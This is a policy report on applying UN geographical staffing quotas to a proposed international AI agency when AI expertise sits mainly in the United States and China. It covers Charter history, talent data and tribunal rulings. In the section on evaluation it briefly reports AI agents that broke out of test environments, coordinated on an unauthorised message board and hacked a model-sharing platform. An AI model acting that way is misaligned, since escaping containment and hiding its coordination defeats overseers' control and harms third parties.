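# Geographical quotas in staffing an international AI agency when expertise is concentrated in a few countries

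## The staffing rule and the problem AI poses for it

The United Nations hires staff for competence first, and then tries to draw them from as many member states as possible. To do this, UN officials calculate how many posts each state's nationals should hold, and favour candidates from states that fall short. This is one kind of geographical quota, a term that covers any numerical target, range or cap on staff or panel members by nationality or region.

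Scholars and UN officials have proposed an international agency for artificial intelligence, though none exists yet. Such an agency would find the UN's staffing rule hard to apply. It would need people who understand frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and most of those people are nationals or residents of the United States, China and a few other countries. The agency might end up with staff from only a handful of states if it hired the strongest candidates, but it might lack the skills to do its job if it spread posts widely.

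### Two sentences in the Charter

The rule is Article 101(3) of the Charter of the United Nations, the organisation's founding treaty. Its first sentence makes the need for "the highest standards of efficiency, competence, and integrity" the "paramount consideration" in employing staff and setting their conditions of service. Its second requires the organisation to pay "due regard" to recruiting "on as wide a geographical basis as possible". Competence therefore ranks above geography. Neither sentence sets a numerical quota or gives any state a right to a post. The tribunals that hear staff disputes now decide how far the second sentence can justify a particular appointment.

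Under Article 100 of the UN Charter, UN staff may not seek or take instructions from any government, and member states promise not to try to influence them. A Brazilian official therefore does not represent Brazil, which raises the question of why the founders made nationality part of the staffing rule.

Hammarskjöld (1961) recalled in *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, a lecture he gave as UN Secretary-General, that the first plan for the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had nine national secretaries, each with a staff from his own country. Eric Drummond, the League's first Secretary-General, built a single international staff instead. Arthur Balfour, explaining the policy to the League's Council, wrote that no nation or group of nations ought to have a "monopoly" in supplying the staff.

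In 1945 the Preparatory Commission, which planned the United Nations, said that the secretariat (the permanent staff) could not do its work without "the confidence of all the Members", and that it had to be truly international to have that confidence. One delegation therefore proposed that governments should approve the hiring of their own nationals. Most of the others refused, Hammarskjöld recounted, because a veto over individuals would let in political pressure. The founders wanted staff of many nationalities, but they did not want governments to choose them.

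The Commission was also not very worried about the tension between the two sentences. It noted in its report that experience had shown that the principles "can in large measure be reconciled". But it was planning a secretariat with departments for economic and social affairs, law, public information, conferences and administration, and many countries had people trained for that sort of work. It is much less clear that the Commission's optimism is justified for a team that tests frontier models.

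The founders also did not work out what to do when merit and geography conflict. Meron (1982), in *Charter Powers of the United Nations' Secretary-General with regard to the Secretariat*, found that they put merit first but gave no further thought to its exact relation to geography. Nor did they consider weighting by population or budget payments. Even the usual name for the geographical principle, "equitable geographical distribution", comes from Article 23, which deals with seats on the Security Council.

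### How the principle became a number

The UN hired its first staff in a hurry, and their nationalities were unevenly distributed. In October 1946, Americans made up 273 of the 636 internationally recruited staff at headquarters, or 43 per cent, while there were 88 Britons and six Soviet citizens, according to *Administrative Questions*, a chapter of the UN yearbook for 1948–49. By August 1947, according to Meron, nationals of thirteen countries filled 721 of 902 professional and higher posts, and 31 member states, including India and the Soviet Union, were clearly underrepresented.

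That autumn Colombia proposed a quota tied to each state's financial contribution, and the General Assembly's budget committee rejected it by 20 votes to 19, according to the UN General Assembly's *Working of the Secretariat of the United Nations* (1947). The committee then agreed unanimously on a milder text, which became resolution 153 (II). The resolution reaffirmed the primacy of competence and asked the Secretary-General to improve the geographical balance, starting with states that had no nationals on the staff. It also gave a second reason, besides trust, for wanting many nationalities, which was that they would improve the work itself: the secretariat should avoid an "undue predominance of national practices" and profit from the technical competence of all members. The full Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 15 November 1947, according to United Nations records.

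Five months later, in a bulletin of April 1948, the first Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, introduced a rule rather close to what the committee had refused. He told departments to treat a country's share of the staff as reasonable if it lay within 25 per cent of that country's share of the budget. States that paid more than a tenth of the budget got no allowance above their share, and no state with fewer than four nationals on the staff counted as overrepresented. For the higher grades, a department could appoint someone from an overrepresented country only if it could find no suitably qualified candidate from an underrepresented one. Unlike Colombia's quota, Lie's figures guided recruitment and entitled no state to particular posts. The UN came to call these figures desirable ranges.

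Whether a staff counts as balanced depends heavily on the measure used. Under the new yardstick, in August 1949, the Soviet Union had 12 staff, far below its range of 48 to 79, and Britain had 127, above its range of 86 to 115. The United States had 345, a third of the total, but was comfortably within its range because it paid about 40 per cent of the budget.

States that joined after 1955, many of them newly independent, objected to this measure. They argued that a formula tied to payments contradicted the equality of states and ignored population. The Soviet Union instead wanted a "troika" that would split the secretariat equally among socialist, neutralist and Western states. Western delegates replied that geography was subordinate to merit. According to Meron, they also worried that a large weight for population would favour the most populous Asian countries, but they mostly kept this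 to themselves.

The Assembly settled the argument in December 1962 by adding membership and population to the budget contribution as factors. According to the United Nations' *Assessment of the system of desirable ranges* (2018), the Assembly changed the weights several times before fixing the present system, which took effect on 1 January 1988. Secretaries-General have since repeatedly presented it with new sets of options. A working group reported in 1993 that it could not agree on any conclusions, and the basic criteria stayed the same. The founders of an AI agency should probably expect to keep their first formula for a long time.

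### Staff, panels and boards

Governments balance nationalities in three parts of an international organisation, including its staff and its expert panels. Staff are employees whom the head of the organisation appoints and who answer only to the head. Panel members are outside specialists who assess evidence, usually part-time alongside another job. The General Assembly set up such a panel for AI in August 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). Only a limited number of its 40 members may share a nationality.

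Unlike a staff post, a seat on a governing board belongs to a state, and its occupant takes instructions from that state's government. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities and is the usual model for an AI agency, has a board of 35. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) reports that 13 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology and that the member states elect the other 22. A state can therefore openly qualify for a board seat through its technical strength, which Article 101(3) does not allow for staff posts.

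A board can ease some of the pressure on staffing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, places a technical body under an Executive Council and lets any Council member veto the body's decisions. A government that distrusted the staff would at least have that protection, but it would still be judging evidence the staff had gathered, so who they are would still matter. The quotas at issue here are those for staff and expert panels.

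### What an AI agency would do

In 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, backed the idea of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). On 23 November 2026 he asked member states to set up a multilateral framework with independent oversight by 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

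It is doubtful that they will. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) found that 128 of the 194 speeches at the Assembly's general debate that autumn mentioned AI, and equitable access was a prominent theme. The same week, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance".

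The proposals differ on what an agency should do. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a survey that found seven institutional models in the literature, from building scientific consensus to enforcing restrictions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that authors who borrow from the nuclear field mostly have in mind safety standards, monitoring and verification. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives the most detailed sequence. The agency would first evaluate frontier models and link up national AI safety institutes, then develop safeguards, monitor compliance with them, and finally try out audits and inspections of data centres.

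Only some of these tasks require rare expertise. Many countries can supply the engineers, lawyers and regulators suited to much of the work on standards, such as agreeing on terminology or procedures for managing risk. They can also supply people to train officials, widen access to AI, and run the agency itself.

Evaluation is harder to staff. An evaluator has to know how developers train a frontier model, how to draw out abilities it does not readily show, and what might be wrong when its behaviour looks fine. The Center on International Cooperation recounts a case from July 2026 in which AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. An agency asked to establish what had happened would need people who could reconstruct it from the technical records and tell when a company's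 explanation was incomplete.

Verification falls somewhere in between. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. Designing such a check and making sure nobody has tampered with the chips takes specialists in hardware and security. But once the protocol has been tested, well-trained inspectors from almost any country may be enough to carry it out on site.

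The AI industry's structure makes scarce expertise even scarcer. Belfield thinks that frontier AI governance can concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies, and that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three firms. By comparison, each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield sees this concentration as an advantage for oversight because there are few places to watch, but with so few employers, few people have first-hand experience. A candidate who has it may well have worked for a company that the agency is about to evaluate.

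### A model agency with four aims

To show how a quota would work, this report uses a model agency, a hypothetical body with the UN's 193 member states and 300 professional posts (specialists and managers, not clerical or support staff). The agency recruits under the wording of Article 101(3). The figure of 300 is assumed for the arithmetic.

The model agency's small size leaves little room to spread posts across countries. It has about one and a half posts per member state, compared with nearly 19 at the UN, which calculated its ranges from 3,600 posts at the end of 2017. The UN rule does not require hiring a national of every member state, but doing so would take 193 of the agency's posts and leave 107 for all other hires. The arithmetic would be different for an agency that grew out of a coalition. Belfield would build one from the network of safety institutes, which had ten countries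 and the EU's AI Office as members, but not China.

The model agency has four aims that can conflict, including competence and legitimacy. Competence is the ability to do the technical work well enough that a company or government cannot dismiss the results on technical grounds. Legitimacy is the acceptance of the agency's authority and findings by governments, including those that dislike a particular finding. Competence supports legitimacy to some extent, since a botched evaluation won't persuade governments. But the two conflict when the best available team comes from one country and a rival government dismisses its work for that reason.

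Representation of developing countries is a separate aim, because a wider geographical basis does not guarantee it. Replacing an American with a Norwegian, for example, spreads an agency's posts more widely but adds no one from a developing country. Meron relates that when Costa Rica proposed in 1972 that UN recruiters pay more attention to underrepresented countries, "particularly the developing countries", the Secretary-General pointed out that preference had until then gone to underrepresented states whatever their level of development. An AI agency also has a practical reason to hire from developing countries, because its staff learn things that their home countries may have few other ways of learning.

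The fourth aim is security. Evaluators may need access to a model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would want, and inspectors would learn where a country keeps its most advanced chips. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company yet met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably stop criminal syndicates or insiders. An agency holding secrets from several companies and two rival powers would be a more tempting target than any one of them. The United States might refuse to give a team with Chinese members access to a model, but China would have little reason to believe the findings of a team without them.

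Creating an agency quickly could make all of this worse. If states did create one within a year, it would probably recruit first where the experts already are, much as the UN did in 1946. The UN's mix of nationalities was then slow to change. According to Meron, Hammarskjöld observed in 1956 that there was limited opportunity to change it because so many of the staff had settled into permanent careers. He wanted to keep most of the staff on a career basis and fill some posts for fixed terms, with people on loan from national civil services and other institutions, so that vacancies would come up more often.

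## Measuring where AI expertise is

To judge whether a quota is realistic, the founders of the model agency would need to know roughly how many suitable candidates each country has, which depends on how they assign people to countries. Kaiming He, for example, is hard to assign. According to *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took a doctorate in Hong Kong and joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, where he and his co-authors wrote the most cited paper of this century. He now has a permanent post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and also works for Google DeepMind. He would count as Chinese by first degree and American by workplace, but a UN-style quota goes by nationality, so he would count for whichever country issued his passport.

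There is good data on where AI researchers work and where they took their first degrees. Data on their citizenship is incomplete. Data on who has worked at a company that trains frontier models is even less complete, although that experience is probably the closest match to what an evaluation team needs.

### Authors at the main conference

Most estimates start from the public author lists of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the largest and most prestigious meeting in the field. It accepts about a quarter of submitted papers.

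*The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), by the think tank MacroPolo, was the standard source until MacroPolo closed in 2025. For the first edition, researchers sampled 675 authors from the 2019 NeurIPS conference and looked up where each had earned a first degree, attended graduate school and found work. The second edition did the same for 2022.

Two newer studies cover the 2025 conference. The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent* applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026), traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors. The table sets their results beside older ones from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) and ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering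 AI?*.

| NeurIPS authors | First degree in China | First degree in US | Work in China | Work in US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, sample of 675 | 29% | 20% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022, second edition | 47% | 18% | 28% | 42% |
| 2025, random sample of 600 papers | 51% | 12% | 37% | 32% |
| 2025, more than 10,000 traced authors | 57% | 13% | 41% | 34% |

China is ahead by country of first degree in all four rows, but it overtook the United States by country of work only after 2022. An agency still relying on the 2019 figures in 2025 would have been badly wrong about where AI expertise was.

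The two 2025 studies differ by four to six percentage points for China, probably because they sampled researchers differently. As Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, the larger study uses career histories that researchers enter themselves on OpenReview, the website through which they submit papers. Ma and Yang processed these histories with AI tools and had people check the results. But if Chinese researchers fill in their profiles more fully than others, the study will overstate China's share. I would therefore put more weight on the other study's random sample, even though it is smaller.

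No other country comes close to the leading two. In The Economist's ranking of countries by workplace, South Korea, Britain and Germany each have about 4 per cent, Singapore has about 3 per cent, and Canada and Switzerland have about 2 per cent each. Together with China and the United States, these countries account for 88 per cent of the total. (The counts in the ranking add up to about 5,760, well above the number of authors in the sample, so only the proportions mean much.)

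China's lead is bigger in broader headcounts. The data firm Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. Many of China's researchers are too junior for an international agency, since 47 per cent are students, compared with about 30 per cent in the West. Even excluding students, China has nearly three times as many researchers as the United States.

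Headcounts also depend heavily on who qualifies as a researcher. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), uses data from another firm, Zeki, which counts people with visible AI work such as papers, data repositories and new models. Zeki counts 220,520 in the United States, about sixteen times Digital Science's figure. Its data does not cover China, so it cannot be used to compare the two countries.

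### From degrees and workplaces to passports

None of these datasets records citizenship. MacroPolo used the country of a researcher's first degree as a proxy for nationality, which it acknowledged was imperfect (MacroPolo, 2019). Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher, grew up in Sichuan but took her first degree at Princeton, so this method would classify her as American by origin. MacroPolo's finding that 42 per cent of top researchers in 2022 were "foreign nationals" working abroad relies on the same proxy.

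Still, data on degrees and workplaces together show how much counting experts by nationality could change the results. Of every 100 researchers in the Carnegie Endowment study, 57 took their first degree in China. About 39 of those 57 still work there, and the other 18 work abroad. The Economist found that roughly 35 per cent of authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree, and about as many had an American one. If the same shares hold for the 34 in every 100 researchers who work in the United States, about 12 of them took their first degree in China, 12 in the United States and 10 elsewhere.

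An agency that recruited only from American universities and companies could therefore end up with about as many people of Chinese origin as of American origin. A Chinese citizen working in California would count for China. If they became an American citizen, they would count for the United States and would no longer be Chinese in law, because China does not recognise dual citizenship. Chinese citizens could make up about 40 to 57 per cent of the conference's authors, depending on how many authors of Chinese origin abroad have changed nationality. The plausible range for American citizens is about 13 to 34 per cent, which is proportionally wider. This makes any comparison between a national quota and the pool of candidates uncertain.

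People who have settled abroad are the hardest to classify. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had earned their first degree in China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. Some have presumably become American citizens, but Sheehan and Zhuang did not track citizenship.

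The best evidence on actual citizenship is about students. According to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), people without American citizenship earn nearly half of the AI-relevant doctorates awarded by American universities. An agency that recruited new graduates from these universities could find many nationalities on a single campus.

The difference between workplace and origin is especially large for India. In 2019, 11 per cent of the sampled researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in India, or about 44 of the 675 people in the full sample. Nearly all the Indian researchers in that sample had left India. By 2022, according to MacroPolo, about a fifth of India's top researchers were staying. A recruiter who looked for Indian citizens only in India would therefore miss most of the strongest candidates.

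Where AI researchers work is also changing. Among researchers with a Chinese first degree, the share working in China rose from 57 per cent in 2022 to 69 per cent in 2025, the Carnegie Endowment found. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89 per cent between 2017 and 2025, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone, although slightly more still arrive than leave.

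The Carnegie Endowment reports a much larger net gain for the United States: 2,145 researchers, or about 21 per cent of its sample. This is the difference between the 34 per cent who work in the United States and the 13 per cent who took their first degree there, so it covers moves over whole careers, while Stanford's figures cover recent moves. If the recent pattern continues, it will become harder to find Chinese citizens with experience of American laboratories and easier to find those with experience of Chinese ones.

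### What conference papers miss

A NeurIPS paper shows that someone can do good research, but not that they have trained or tested a frontier model. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models that Epoch AI, a research group, identified in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba alone produced 42. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 models, and several leading companies also did not disclose how much training data they used or how long training took.

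Engineers at these companies have seen which training methods raise a model's test scores without giving it the ability the test is meant to measure, and how much better a model performs when it is prompted well. Outsiders can learn some of this by experimenting with open models. But a long list of papers doesn't show that a professor has seen a frontier training run, and an engineer who has seen several may have published nothing since joining the company.

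The conference figures are probably too favourable to China. The Economist points out that Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and that China's open-source culture may encourage them to publish. Leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories. The United States also produced 50 notable models in 2025, compared with 30 for China and five for South Korea, though these counts are a poor guide to how many people worked on each model.

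Older data show the same pattern. According to MacroPolo figures cited by ITIF, 57 per cent of the most elite 2 per cent of researchers worked in the United States in 2022, compared with 42 per cent of the wider group. China was catching up quickly in both groups, so the difference may well be smaller now.

Nobody has published a count of frontier laboratory staff by nationality, so the evidence comes from a few lists of names. All 11 of the researchers Meta named when it set up its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were immigrants, and seven were born in China (Metz and Tan, 2025, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*). The Economist looked at 483 people whom OpenAI credited for GPT-5 and found that 15 per cent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The two results are hard to compare because Meta's list was a small group of star researchers, while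 OpenAI's included people in marketing, design and management.

China also has people who learned to build advanced models without leaving the country. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised its rivals in January 2025 with its R1 model, and none of the model's core contributors had a degree from abroad. An agency looking for Chinese evaluators with relevant experience would not have to rely on people who had worked in California.

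### Africa, Latin America and South Asia

Only 47 countries appear in The Economist's ranking, so 146 of the UN's 193 member states have no researchers in it. Africa has two researchers on the list, one each for Kenya and South Africa. Brazil, Chile and Colombia have three each and are the only Latin American countries included. India has 28 and Pakistan has one. Africa, Latin America and South Asia together account for about 0.7 per cent of the total, although they have a large share of the world's people and governments. A sample of 600 papers will miss some countries with only a few authors, but a full count would probably not change the proportions much.

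The gap seems to be growing. In *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race*, Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues (2025) sorted two decades of authors at NeurIPS and two similar conferences by the income of the country where they worked. They found that low- and middle-income countries were clearly under-represented, and increasingly so in recent years. They also found that Africa was largely absent from the list of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, which means few people there can practise on large models in their own countries.

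However, the geographical distribution is quite different for people who are competent in AI but do not publish at the top conferences. Zeki counts 50,460 AI authors and inventors in India, more than in Germany, and 11,100 in Brazil, more than in Switzerland. ThePrint reports that AI skills appear in Indian LinkedIn profiles at three times the global average. India has about 23 per cent as many people as the United States in Zeki's data, but less than 2 per cent as many in The Economist's ranking.

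Part of the reason is that a smaller share of the people Zeki counts in India have doctorates, about 19 per cent compared with 42 per cent in the United States. Even among those with doctorates, India has only a tenth as many as the United States, so other things must matter too, such as access to computing power and the departure of the strongest students. The right count for an agency to use depends on the post. Zeki's is more relevant to hiring someone to build and maintain testing software, while the conference figures, despite their faults, are a better guide for hiring someone to design new tests for a frontier model.

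The data are weakest for Africa. Zeki's dataset covers no African countries, and South Africa is the only one in the LinkedIn talent migration figures that Stanford HAI publishes. In those figures, India lost about 1.3 AI specialists per 10,000 LinkedIn members in 2025, while Brazil, Chile, Mexico and South Africa each lost fewer than 0.1. These small losses do not necessarily mean that the four countries keep their specialists, because a country with few specialists has few to lose. Most counts also go by workplace, so a Kenyan researcher at Google in London is counted as British. Africans working in AI abroad could be valuable to an agency, but the published figures do not show how many there are.

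### Which skills are scarce

Most of these figures treat AI expertise as a single category, but the agency would need several kinds. No dataset covers all of them in the same way, so the ratings below are partly a matter of judgement.

| Skill | Example of a task | Scarcity outside the leading countries |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating frontier models | Drawing out a dangerous ability that a model does not readily show | Very high |
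| Chip design | Checking whether someone has tampered with a chip | High, but Taiwan and South Korea are strong |
| Protecting model weights | Defending a test facility against a foreign intelligence service | High |
| Running data centres | Comparing a site's power use with its declared activity | Moderate |
| General information security | Managing access to the agency's own network | Low to moderate |
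| Software engineering | Building the systems that run the tests | Low |
| Statistics | Working out how many test runs a finding needs | Low |
| Law | Drafting access and confidentiality agreements | Low |

The evidence on evaluation is thin, because the most relevant people work in companies and national safety institutes. Some published evaluation work falls under research on bias, which includes testing whether a model treats groups of people differently. *Whose fairness?* (2026) counted 1,145 authors in this field in the United States, 241 in China, 183 in Britain, 148 in Germany and 64 in India. The United States has almost five times as many as China, although China has more authors at NeurIPS. The gap may partly reflect what researchers in each country choose to study, but it suggests that a country strong in AI research is not necessarily strong in evaluation.

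A second study, *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026), shows a similar pattern by continent in language technology. Among researchers on bias, fairness and ethics, 48 per cent worked in North America, 39 per cent in Europe, 10 per cent in Asia, under 1 per cent in Africa and none in South America. The samples were small, and every percentage for a single topic is a multiple of two, which suggests about 50 researchers per topic. The study also doesn't cover the skill of testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon, which differs from testing for bias and is probably even rarer.

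Chip expertise is about as concentrated, but in different places. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip. In South Korea, 20 per cent of AI authors and inventors (about 1,200 people) specialise in hardware, the highest proportion of any country in Stanford HAI's data. A hardware team could therefore draw less on the United States and China than an evaluation team. Taiwan is not a UN member state, however, so it would have no share of its own in a quota based on UN membership.

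Data centres are more widespread. The United States has 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country, but ordinary data centres elsewhere employ technicians who understand power, cooling and networks. Most of these technicians lack experience with the very large clusters that train frontier models, but they could probably learn enough about them to serve as inspectors.

In security, people's level of skill matters more than their field. Saudi Arabia has the highest share of its AI authors and inventors working on security, privacy and cryptography, at 15 per cent, but that is only about 500 people. Many countries can supply staff to run a secure office network, but far fewer people know how to protect model weights from a determined government.

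Software engineers are plentiful by comparison. Brazil has the highest proportion of them in Stanford's data, at 18 per cent of its AI authors and inventors, or about 2,000 people. The evidence for statistics is only indirect, but the White House report found that India produces more AI-relevant bachelor's degrees than the United States. A good statistician can learn to analyse model tests without having trained a model, and the agency could teach lawyers the technical background they need. The agency would have little reason to recruit mainly from the United States and China for these posts.

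## What the legal rule permits

Many countries have good lawyers, statisticians and software engineers, so the model agency could fill those posts without having to choose between competence and geographical breadth, the two aims of Article 101(3). Evaluation posts are harder because the strongest applicant will often be American or Chinese, and the agency may have good reasons to want somebody else. How far it could go in preferring another applicant depends on what "paramount consideration" and "due regard" mean.

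The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, discussed the word "paramount" in a 1987 advisory opinion. Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet member of the UN's staff, had sought asylum in the United States, and the Secretary-General did not keep him on when his contract ended. The Court observed that "paramount" does not mean "sole", so competence normally outweighs other considerations but does not exclude them, and even a highly competent person has no right to an appointment. The dispute was about Yakimetz's position as an official on loan from his government, so the Court did not have to decide how much geography could count.

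"Due regard" puts a duty on the organisation but gives candidates no matching right. If a post counts towards the desirable ranges, UN managers must consider whether an applicant comes from an unrepresented or underrepresented state, according to *Other selection considerations status matrix*, a page of the UN's staff selection manual. They do not have to prefer an applicant from such a state. The UN Appeals Tribunal's *Mita Hosali v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2025) confirms that managers may use geography as a criterion but do not have to treat it as decisive.

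### Three ways to read the rule

The legal rule does not settle what to do when one candidate is better and the other comes from a country with no staff at the agency. At least three answers are defensible.

On the strictest reading, competence outranks geography, so a recruiter should consider geography only when two candidates are equally competent. Meron recounts that Western delegates took a similar position in 1961. Besides putting merit first, they argued that "geographical basis" need not mean nationality, since the Charter does not require candidates to be nationals of any particular country. A tie-break rule makes it hard for governments to push weak candidates. But exact ties are rare, especially for specialised posts, so the second sentence of Article 101(3) would hardly ever matter. It seems unlikely that the founders intended it to have so little effect.

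A looser reading treats competence as a threshold. A panel decides which applicants can do the job to a high standard, and the head of the organisation then chooses among them and may legitimately consider geography. Competence is still paramount in the sense that nobody below the threshold gets the post. However, the Charter's wording is "highest standards", which sounds like more than passing. The harm also accumulates. Choosing the second-best applicant once may matter little, but a team in which everyone only just passed would be much weaker than a team of first choices.

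The third view is that there is no real conflict, because wide recruitment is part of what makes an international staff competent. In 1948 Trygve Lie argued that the experience and culture of each member state should enrich the secretariat. In 2013 the General Assembly declared that equitable geographical distribution "does not conflict" with the paramount consideration, in a resolution quoted in Carver's *Ringfencing and the General Assembly* (2023). This view has some merit, because a staff that knows only how Americans and Chinese build and use AI will probably miss problems that arise elsewhere.

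However, Lie's argument is about the staff as a whole, and a recruiter has to choose between individuals. It also supports variety of experience more than variety of nationality. A Kenyan citizen who grew up and trained in California may add less variety than one who did so in Kenya, but both count equally towards a quota. Lie himself did not follow the argument through. As Meron points out, he went on to base his figures on budget contributions, which have little to do with culture.

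Some governments and scholars go beyond these three positions. In 1957 delegates from underrepresented countries argued that a political organisation could not treat geography as secondary, which is hard to reconcile with the word "paramount". Meron takes nearly the opposite view, that the desirable ranges themselves erode the merit principle.

### What the tribunals have decided

UN staff cannot normally sue their employer in national courts, so the UN has its own tribunals. The UN Administrative Tribunal heard these disputes until 2009, when the Dispute Tribunal and the Appeals Tribunal replaced it. The tribunals have ruled some things out, but they have not adopted any of the three readings outright.

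The clearest limit comes from the Estabial case, which the United Nations (1983) summarised in its *Juridical Yearbook*. Estabial wanted to become director of the UN's recruitment division, but the personnel office refused to consider him because it had reserved the post for candidates from French-speaking African countries. The Administrative Tribunal held this unlawful. The Secretary-General could legitimately seek a wide geographical basis for staffing, but could not make it the paramount consideration in place of competence. Estabial was entitled to compete for the promotion, though not to receive it. The Tribunal awarded him two months' salary for his exclusion and for long delays in handling his appeal.

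In *Judgement No. 533* (1991), the UN Administrative Tribunal had more difficulty with a less direct kind of reservation. Amer Araim, who had joined the UN on loan from the Iraqi government, was a senior officer in the UN's Centre against Apartheid. When a Ukrainian branch chief was about to retire, Araim asked to compete for the job. The head of the Centre instead interviewed four Ukrainians and chose one of them. He could do so because a 1980 General Assembly resolution allowed the UN to replace some staff on fixed-term contracts with people of the same nationality, so that their countries did not lose representation.

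The Tribunal accepted that the UN could limit the search to Ukrainians, even though Ukraine had 27 staff and was well within its range of 22 to 32. But it also held that the UN owed every eligible candidate full and fair consideration. Araim could have been chosen only if the UN had found no satisfactory Ukrainian, so considering him could not have changed the outcome. He received $5,000. It is difficult to see how a manager could have limited the search in this way and still given other candidates a real chance.

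Managers have much more freedom once a panel has drawn up a list of suitable candidates. The UN Appeals Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2024-UNAT-1502* (2024) concerned the UN human rights office's choice of a coordinator for its fact-finding mission on Venezuela. The panel recommended three men, ranking a Briton first, a Spaniard second and a Swiss third. The High Commissioner chose the Spaniard, citing his status as a permanent staff member, his several years in an acting role, his qualifications and experience, and the office's commitment to geographical diversity. The Tribunal found each reason valid and held that she did not have to choose the top-ranked candidate, since all three were suitable.

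The case supports the threshold reading less than it first appears to. The judges described the two men as close contenders, and geography was only one of the four reasons for the choice. It was also a strange reason, because Britain and Spain belong to the same UN regional group. The office argued that the Spaniard already counted in its statistics, while the Briton, on a temporary contract, would have added another Westerner. That logic would favour almost any insider over any outsider from the same region. The UN Dispute Tribunal's *Judgment No. UNDT/2023/112* (2023), the first ruling in the case, noted that the UN's staffing provisions refer to nationality, not regional groups. It upheld the choice mainly because the High Commissioner wanted to promote an experienced member of staff.

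Geography played a larger part in the UN Dispute Tribunal's *UNDT/2022/086, Amr Nour* (2022). The Secretary-General lawfully considered geographical diversity and gender when he made the final choice among recommended candidates. Nour had not convinced the judges that he was better than the woman who got the job. Geography alone did not outweigh a clear difference in ability in any of these cases.

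The case of Mita Hosali shows how an organisation can lose even when it has this freedom. Hosali, an Indian deputy director with four decades at the UN, applied to run its news and media division. She and a British man both met all the required competencies, though he fully satisfied all 33 interview indicators and she fully satisfied 25. The panel's notes in his favour included "Brit, male, Geo diversity". The panel ignored geography for her, although the Appeals Tribunal pointed out that an Indian could also have added to the department's diversity and that men already outnumbered women there.

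No one had properly recorded why the Secretary-General chose him, either. The UN announced the decision in a one-sentence email and gave its reasons only after Hosali complained. The Tribunal awarded her compensation for the lost chance but left the appointment in place. Estabial and Araim also received money rather than the job, so these rulings probably deter a determined manager less than their wording suggests.

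The Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears staff cases from many other organisations, has considered a case about correcting an early imbalance in staff nationalities. According to the United Nations summary, the European Patent Organisation had to recruit many Germans when it began. To balance its staff, it required fewer years of experience from other nationals for a limited period, for both recruitment and promotion. Spangenberg, a German, lost a promotion because of this and complained.

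The ILO tribunal said that organisations may set quotas for recruitment but should normally treat officials equally once they have started work. It allowed an exception in this case because the organisation had begun in an unusual way and the rule applied for a strictly limited time. An AI agency that hired mostly Americans and Chinese in its first year would be in a similar position. It could favour other nationalities in later recruitment, but extending that preference to promotions without an end date would be risky.

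### The rule against national posts

The General Assembly has its own rule against reserved posts. In 1980 it reaffirmed that no post should be the "exclusive preserve" of any member state or group of states. The same resolution let the UN replace one Ukrainian with another, so the Assembly banned national posts while protecting some of them. In 1992 it added that, as a general rule, nobody should succeed a compatriot in a senior post. Carver counts more than 15 resolutions against the practice since 1980.

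The practice is much older than the resolutions. Meron writes that in 1946 Lie accepted an understanding among the five great powers about which of them would supply his assistant secretaries-general. Carver, writing for Blue Smoke, which campaigns for more open UN appointments, reports that in 2023 the political affairs department still went to an American, economic and social affairs to a Chinese official, humanitarian affairs to a Briton, peacekeeping to a French official and counter-terrorism to a Russian.

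He argues that the resolutions bind the Secretary-General, because under Article 101(1) the Assembly sets the regulations for appointing staff. But the Assembly has also let the Secretary-General make top appointments outside the normal procedures, and his lawyers have called this discretion "vast".

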